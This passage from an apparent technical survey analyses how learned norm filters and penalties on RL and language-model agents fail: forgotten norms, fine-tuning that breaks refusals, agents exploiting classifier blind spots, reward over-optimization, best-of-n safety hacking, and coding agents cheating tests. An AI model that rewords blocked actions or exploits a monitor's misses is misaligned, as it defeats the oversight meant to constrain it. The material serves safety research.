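With learning stopped and random choice removed, the agent never tried to enter the zone, so it had internalized the norm in that game. While it was still learning, however, the probability of a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%, even after it had mastered Pong. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent that avoids the zone stops receiving the penalty and later updates overwrite what it learned. Agents that received the penalty but were never blocked also kept entering the zone occasionally, although the penalty was larger than anything they could gain in a game.

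A designer who wants to remove the norm model should therefore stop the learning first, then test the exact version of the policy that will be used. A version from a few minutes earlier might have come from one of the periods when the policy had forgotten what it learned.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a more encouraging result for agents that learned under a shield for 1,000 games and then continued learning without it. They kept performing better than agents that had never had a shield. Performance was better still when the shield was faded out, with its probability of acting reduced gradually from 1 to 0. The shield had helped the agents find a rare reward, and they still knew how to reach it. This result concerns reward, though, and only the agents with an active shield never broke the safety rules. If breaking the rules increased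 reward, fading out the filter would let the agent gradually discover this.

For language models, the KL term that ties a model to its starting point slows the loss of a norm. Suppose a violation earns g more points than the alternative, the norm penalty was λ, and the original model was equally likely to choose either. By the formula for a single decision in the previous section, the odds of a violation after norm training and n further rounds on task reward alone are

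exp(((n + 1) · g − λ)/β),

provided each round ties the model to the version before it. With g = 1, λ = 3 and β = 1, the model commits the violation 12% of the time after norm training. One more round raises this to 27%, two to 50% and three to 73%. The penalty's effect never goes away, but each round adds the violation's reward again. If the violation earned nothing extra, the norm would survive any number of rounds.

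The formula leaves out changes that spread through shared weights, and in practice these can be large. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial chatbot model trained to refuse harmful requests, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples at a cost of less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals of the models they tested, but by less. Refusing harmful requests differs from avoiding theft in a game, but the experiment shows that a trained restriction can weaken without any reward for breaking it.

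Narrow task training doesn't always have this effect. Singh's selfish training in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed a large model's accuracy on the ETHICS questions. But that test measures whether a model can recognize wrongdoing, and a model that recognizes wrongdoing may still commit it. Tennant and colleagues could directly measure how much selfish training erodes a learned norm by putting it after moral training instead of before.

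### Steering trained agents in the opposite direction

Replacing a norm can mean reversing it. Mujtaba and colleagues took the MACHIAVELLI agents that had trained with the artificial conscience and added a filter that favored violations. They argue that a designer may need to undo training that targeted the wrong behavior. At α = 0.8, where the classifiers have four times as much weight as the policy, the scores were as follows, with a random player at 100:

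| Violation | Conscience agent | Conscience agent steered toward violations | Reward-only agent | Reward-only agent steered toward violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 98.4 | 162.1 | 141.8 | 158.8 |
| Killing | 102.3 | 163.0 | 162.2 | 144.4 |
| Intending harm | 113.8 | 164.4 | 171.5 | 156.5 |
| Stealing | 104.9 | 137.3 | 134.4 | 136.6 |
| Trespassing | 102.3 | 116.2 | 197.3 | 120.5 |
| Unfairness | 120.6 | 108.2 | 171.7 | 101.6 |

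Deception and killing reached or passed the level of reward-only agents, which had never had a conscience, and intended harm came close. Stealing also passed that level, though Mujtaba and colleagues describe its increase as relatively small. Trespassing rose only a little. The filter was supposed to increase unfairness, but unfairness fell, probably because the fairness classifier was the least accurate.

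The filter doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't erase what the agents learned in training, although the paper presents the experiment that way. Setting α back to 0 would restore the conscience agent exactly. In the last column of the table, steering had similar results whether or not the agent had trained with a conscience. At this strength the classifiers determine most of the choices, so the agent's earlier training has little influence.

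The filter also did not turn the conscience agents back into reward-only agents. The steered agents averaged 14.6 points, about half their earlier score, and 110.6 total violations, compared with 162.1 for reward-only agents. Still, the experiment shows that norms in the policy give little protection against someone who controls a strong filter.

Giving the conscience agents a filter that discourages violations brought little benefit. At α = 0.2, the filter cut the reward-only agents' total violations by about a third but lowered the conscience agents' total only from 105.7 to 104.0. The conscience agents also lost a third of their points. At α = 0.8, both groups had a violation total of 96.4 and earned about 13 points. Some individual violations fell by more than the total did, such as killing, which dropped from 102.3 to 74.1 among the conscience agents at α = 0.8.

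The conscience agents had fewer violations left to remove, and Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that training had also shifted the agents' action probabilities. But in Neufeld's Pac-Man experiment, a penalized agent did benefit from a filter, which acted only when the agent was about to break the norm. The poor result here may therefore come from the mixing rule, which also affects harmless choices.

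### The cost of changing the norm

With a deployment-only filter, the designer can change the norm model without changing the policy. Saunders and colleagues did the reverse in Pong, keeping their classifier and changing the agent. They moved the classifier to agents with other network designs, to one with a different learning algorithm and to one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier blocked every violation, and all the agents still mastered the game. Pong is an easy case because the paddle can always move up at the last moment. A filter for a game with traps like the merchant's cellar would need to look further ahead.

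Replacing a filter is harder if the policy trained under the old one. Wu and colleagues consider it critical to use the same filter during and after training, and Oh and colleagues assume this in their theorem. With a new filter, the agent may run into blocks it never learned to plan around, or keep avoiding actions that are now allowed.

The effect of changing the norm depends on whether it becomes looser or stricter. When a norm becomes looser, an agent that trained for points alone can take the newly permitted actions at once, because it has already learned their value. An agent that learned under a penalty or a ban may keep avoiding them. When a norm becomes stricter, any of these agents may pursue rewards that the new filter blocks. More training can fix both problems, but avoiding retraining is the main advantage of replacing only the filter.

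With a norm penalty, the agent has to retrain after every change to the norm model, and starting from the old policy isn't necessarily faster. In the superhero example, an agent with a strong norm against violence would need about 20,000 games to try the forbidden action once. This persistence is useful if the norm model is removed, but it delays correction when the designer has decided that the norm was wrong. Copying a new filter into the policy, as Gadipudi and colleagues do, would avoid this delay because the designer can generate the relevant scenes directly.

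A new norm model has its own cost, which is mostly the cost of examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time per label × observations per violation × number of violations needed.

In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a violation, and the classifier needed 120 violations, so labeling took a little over four hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a violation, and collecting 120 violations would have taken 110 days. A designer who needs examples for a new norm model would therefore do better to collect them from an untrained agent than from one that already follows the norm. For norms in text, people can write the examples, as crowdworkers did for ETHICS, so the time needed doesn't have to depend on the agent's behavior.

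Repairing an existing classifier can take much less work. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 frames, then retrained the classifier. The agent's death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

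## Which choice puts the classifier under optimization pressure

Repairing a norm model fixes only the mistakes someone has noticed. An agent searching for reward may find the others first, because a violation the norm model misses earns its full reward. This push toward actions that score well because the classifier is wrong about them is called optimization pressure. It can come from learning or from picking the best of several options, so a filter added after training is also exposed to it.

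### Three routes to the same mistake

Suppose a norm model classifies "steal the map" and "grab the map" as theft, but not "pocket the map". In the game, all three commands take the map and earn 1 point.

With a norm penalty in training, stealing or grabbing the map gets a reward of 1 − λ, while pocketing it gets 1. The agent learns from the reward alone that pocketing gets a higher reward, without needing any information about the classifier.

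If the filter stays on during training, the reward doesn't change, but the agent can get the map only by pocketing it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that the agent in effect trains in an environment protected by the filter, and the filter's mistakes are part of that environment. Langlois and Everitt showed that how far the agent learns to plan around blocked commands depends on its learning rule. But a theft that the filter lets through earns its reward under any of those rules. Some agents trained against a monitor or a learned filter have learned to evade it.

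The problem can be worse when the filter is still learning. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a backup policy alongside the task policy and block any action whose estimated risk is too high. Their safety guarantee requires the risk check to be correct. While the estimates are still poor, the filter can let a dangerous action through, and the task policy can learn that the action earns reward.

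With a deployment-only filter, the policy values all three commands at 1, so it has no preference for the one that passes. The filter removes the other two, and the agent takes the one that remains. The agent has learned nothing about the classifier, so it is no more likely to propose "pocket" in the next scene. But it has still stolen the map, because choosing the best remaining option led it to the same mistake.

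*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A fixed procedure that picks high-scoring outputs from a fixed model can concentrate on the scorer's errors, but adaptation begins when someone repeatedly revises the model's weights or prompt against the same scorer. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of outputs that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favored, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve. A frozen policy is therefore free of learned adaptation only if nothing else carries information from one attempt to the next. An agent that keeps notes on which commands went through is adapting to the norm model, and so is a developer who rewords the agent's instructions until the filter blocks less.

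GALAD's action proposer is a mixed case. Delphi graded commands that players had already typed, and those players weren't trying to get past it. But any violation Delphi missed kept its full weight in the proposer's training, and the agent could then learn to choose that violation for the reward.

### Twenty wordings of one theft

Suppose a norm model misses 5% of violations, and the agent's list contains 20 wordings of one profitable violation. If the misses are independent, the norm model has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of catching all 20. In the other 64% of cases, at least one wording passes, which is enough to let the agent choose the violation.

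Misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because a classifier that recognizes one wording of an act will often recognize the others. If the 20 wordings fall into four groups, and the classifier treats all the wordings in a group alike, the chance that at least one passes drops to 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If it treats all 20 alike, the chance is 5%. Real norm models probably fall somewhere in between, since new descriptions of the same actions reversed some verdicts in the tests by Al Nahian and colleagues.

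A frozen policy faces these odds again in each new scene, whereas training with a penalty teaches the agent to keep using the wording that passes. Suppose the violation is worth 1 point, the honest alternative 0.9 and the penalty 10, and one of the 20 wordings passes. The 19 caught wordings end up with Q-values of −9, and the passing one keeps its value of 1. An agent that samples from a softmax then uses the passing wording 52% of the time and one of the 19 caught wordings about once in 2,000 choices. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action uses the passing wording in every game. The norm model detects almost no violations by either agent.

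The habit can also spread through a neural network's shared weights, so an agent that has learned to "pocket" maps may try to "pocket" a wallet. If the norm model fails to flag the word there too, the agent will find that error on its first attempt rather than by luck.

The Jiminy Cricket results can't show how much of this happened to agents with real norm models. A filter with true labels eliminated nearly all of the filtered agents' remaining violations, so the classifier had missed most of them. Because the filter was on during training, the agents may have learned to exploit some of these misses, but the averages don't distinguish those from ordinary errors. Comparing the classifier's miss rate at the start and end of training would distinguish them.

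### The over-optimization curves of 2022

Researchers have measured this kind of pressure most carefully on reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Optimizing a language model against a reward model at first improves its answers by human standards. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

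Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how results change as a language model is optimized further against a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

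They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-n selection, leaves the language model alone, draws n answers and returns the one that the small reward model scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the final behavior had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 2 for twenty candidates, 5.9 for a thousand,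 and 10 for 60,000. If answers can tie, the formula is an upper bound.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the improvement in the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α describes how fast optimization helps at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors use up the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

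Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing them. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the methods performed much alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. The experiment therefore doesn't show that selection is safer for a given amount of apparent improvement.

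The two methods differ in how far they usually move the agent's behavior. Choosing among 20 candidates can't move it more than about 2 nats of KL divergence from the unfiltered policy, however wrong the classifier is. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The earlier result that a penalty and a graded filter of equal strength have the same effect on a single decision, errors included, assumes the filter can reweight every possible action, which a filter on a short list can't do.

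These experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer work supports the general picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further optimization risks making the answers worse. More data raises this limit only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by 40%. The same law fitted best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, though Aouad and colleagues have yet to test it on policies that were actually trained.

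### When a frozen model picks the winner

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains over-optimization at decision time with the winner's curse. In an auction where nobody knows an item's exact value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Likewise, the scorer has often overrated the highest-scoring candidate, and a larger pool of candidates makes a serious overestimate more likely.

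For best-of-n and similar methods, true quality provably has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect scorer doesn't always cause a decline. For example, a scorer that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a bound on the loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the selected answer falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

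C/N + √(N · ε²).

N is the number of candidates, ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the original model's answers, and C is large if the original model rarely produces good answers. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the pool also contains more answers that the scorer misjudges. Best-of-n can adjust both terms only through N. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like the second term, so this growth isn't just the result of a loose bound.

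*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, also warns that using a flawed reward model to pick the top answer, instead of training on it, can make reward hacking worse. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, view best-of-n more favorably. They prove that some proposed replacements are suboptimal when judged by how often their answers win direct comparisons. But they find that best-of-n can still exploit the scorer's errors, and they offer a variant that provably doesn't.

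The winner's curse applies more directly to some norm filters than to others. The mixing rule of Mujtaba and colleagues favors whichever option the classifiers rate least likely to be a violation, so at high α the winner's curse applies directly. A threshold filter only rules out options that score above the threshold, and the agent's Q-values choose among the rest, so scoring far below the threshold gives an option no advantage.

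### Filtering first, then choosing

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this two-step arrangement. A frozen model produces N candidates, a learned safety classifier removes those it flags, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring candidate from the rest. The paper separates two causes of failure. One is contamination, the share of violations among the candidates that pass. The other is amplification, the extra probability those violations gain when the reward model chooses a candidate.

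Many of the actions that pass a filter can be violations even when the classifier is accurate. For example, suppose an agent trained only for points proposes a violation 90% of the time, and the norm model misses 5% of violations and never flags a harmless action. Out of 100 proposals, 4.5 violations and 10 harmless actions pass on average. If the agent keeps drawing proposals until one passes, 31% of its actions break the norm, which is far below 90% but still far above the 5% that the miss rate might suggest.

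Amplification depends on which candidates score highest. If a fraction ε of the candidates are missed violations, and these always outscore everything else that passes, the agent picks one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same formula as in the example with 20 wordings. Wachi and colleagues prove that this probability can approach 1 as N grows, no matter how small ε is or how accurate both models are on average.

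In the simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for the unsafe candidates that passed as for the safe ones. The share of selected outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed kept the share near 2.3%, so the increase came from the reward model's ranking.

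With real language models, the effect was smaller and its direction depended on the reward model. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and used a separate classifier to determine which were actually harmful. When the Beaver reward model selected the final answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

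Both reward models ranked the same filtered answers. With 256 candidates, every answer that passed the filter was harmful in 1.6% of cases. A harmful answer beat a harmless one in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, which accounts for the difference between the two.

An agent trained only for game points is likely to resemble the Beaver case. Violations often earn points in Jiminy Cricket and MACHIAVELLI, so the agent's Q-values tend to rank them near the top, and a violation that the norm model misses will often outrank the harmless options. Training with a norm penalty lowers the rank of the violations that the norm model catches, but not of those it misses. The frozen policy hasn't learned where the norm model is wrong, but it proposes many violations that the norm model has to catch. The penalized policy proposes fewer, but the norm model misses a larger share of them.

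This also limits what a designer gains by using one norm model as both penalty and filter, because training has already removed most of the violations the filter would catch. Neufeld's Pac-Man agent did well with this combination, but its supervisor applied exact rules and had no blind spots to exploit. With a learned norm model, a second classifier trained on different data would make a better filter.

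### Limiting the pressure

A common remedy is to keep the agent close to its starting policy. For a pool that has already passed the filter, Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a violation is at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

Here κ is the share of violations in that pool, and C measures how strongly the final choice favors some candidates over others, with C = 1 meaning no preference. If κ is 1% and C is 2, the chance of a violation is at most 11% for any number of candidates. But if κ is 31%, as in the example above, even an agent with no preference breaks the norm 31% of the time. Keeping the agent's preference weak limits amplification but doesn't reduce contamination, the share of violations already in the pool.

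The effect of a KL term therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. Tying a penalized agent to an ordinary pretrained language model keeps it near human habits, whereas tying a filtered agent to a policy trained for points keeps it near the violations the filter is meant to stop.

Distance is also only a rough guide to risk. In a small example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but a faulty scorer gives the second one a point, so the average undeserved score is 0.33. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% is a fairly large move, with a KL divergence of 0.280, yet it lowers the undeserved score to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% is a tiny move, with a KL divergence of 0.013, but it raises the score to 0.40. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold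 score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Huang and colleagues developed a more careful selection method called InferenceTimePessimism. It draws many candidates but uses a setting separate from N to limit how much more likely any one of them can become. Its guaranteed level of performance doesn't fall as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution*, also from 2026, applies pessimism in another way. In its tests on grade-school math problems, accuracy was still rising at pool sizes where ordinary best-of-n had begun to decline. Pessimism can make results worse when the ranking happens to be good. With the Skywork reward model, a pessimistic method returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection.

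Reducing the number of candidates is simpler. The chance that a list contains a missed violation is at most the number of candidates times the chance that any single candidate is one. If one proposal in a hundred is a violation that the norm model would miss, a list of four contains at least one at most 4% of the time, while a list of 256 independent proposals does so 92% of the time. An agent choosing among the four or so printed options in a MACHIAVELLI scene therefore has little opportunity for this kind of search, and an agent that writes its own commands has much more.

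A short list may also leave out the best harmless action, and the right length is hard to know. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the length at which true quality peaks, but it needs a sample of candidates with true scores. Huang and colleagues note that the best length may differ from prompt to prompt. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, instead adjust how varied the candidates are. Their agent samples actions freely when it estimates that no violation is near and stays with its most typical actions when it estimates that one is. It learns two estimates of the hazard and acts on whichever predicts more danger. It met the safety limits on every task they tested.

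If an agent can retry after a refusal, a limit on the number of candidate actions no longer holds. Each time a coding agent rewrites a blocked command, it adds a candidate, and it learns something about the reviewer from each refusal. Wachi and colleagues exclude this kind of search from their theory, and suspect that it amplifies a filter's errors more than independent draws do. Anthropic and OpenAI restore a limit by stopping the agent after repeated denials.

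### Retraining the classifier and checking it with another

Designers can also collect the norm model's mistakes and retrain it. For reward models, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by

β · d · log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first few retrainings do the most good for the effort they take. The estimate assumes that α and β don't change between rounds and that the distances covered in each round add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found the same diminishing gains in an experiment. Restarting each round from the original model was most reliable, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that carried over what they had learned often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

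That last result matters for norm penalties because an agent that habitually pockets things may continue to do so even after retraining with a repaired norm model.

Missed violations are easier to find in the penalized agent, however. A filter's log of blocked actions doesn't include the violations the filter missed, so someone has to look for them among the actions the agent took. With a frozen policy, they may be rare and scattered. In about half of its games, the penalized agent in the earlier example used the wording that got past the classifier, so a person who read 20 transcripts would see it about ten times.

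To notice the problem, the designer needs a measurement that wasn't used in training. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model for this. For a norm penalty, the designer could use a second norm model. If violations fall when measured by the first model but not by the second, the agent has probably learned the first model's blind spots. The designer also has to avoid using the second model for smaller decisions, such as which version of the policy to keep or where to set the threshold, because those choices would gradually fit the agent to the second model too.

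Wahi points out that new test scenes and a new evaluator catch different failures. New scenes show whether an agent has memorized the old ones, but the original norm model will miss "pocket" in them too. A second norm model can catch that wording, unless it shares the error. Suppose the first model misses 100 of an agent's violations. A second model that independently misses 5% of violations would flag about 95 of them. If it shares 60% of the first model's mistakes, it flags 40. Two classifiers trained on ETHICS might both miss some white lies, so either one should be checked by people or by a model with different training data.

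Held-out checks work well for catching coding agents that cheat, but they aren't perfect there either. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark that detects such cheating partly by running the agents' programs on tests the agents never saw. It reports three cases in which an agent's shortcut passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the hidden tests had the same gaps.
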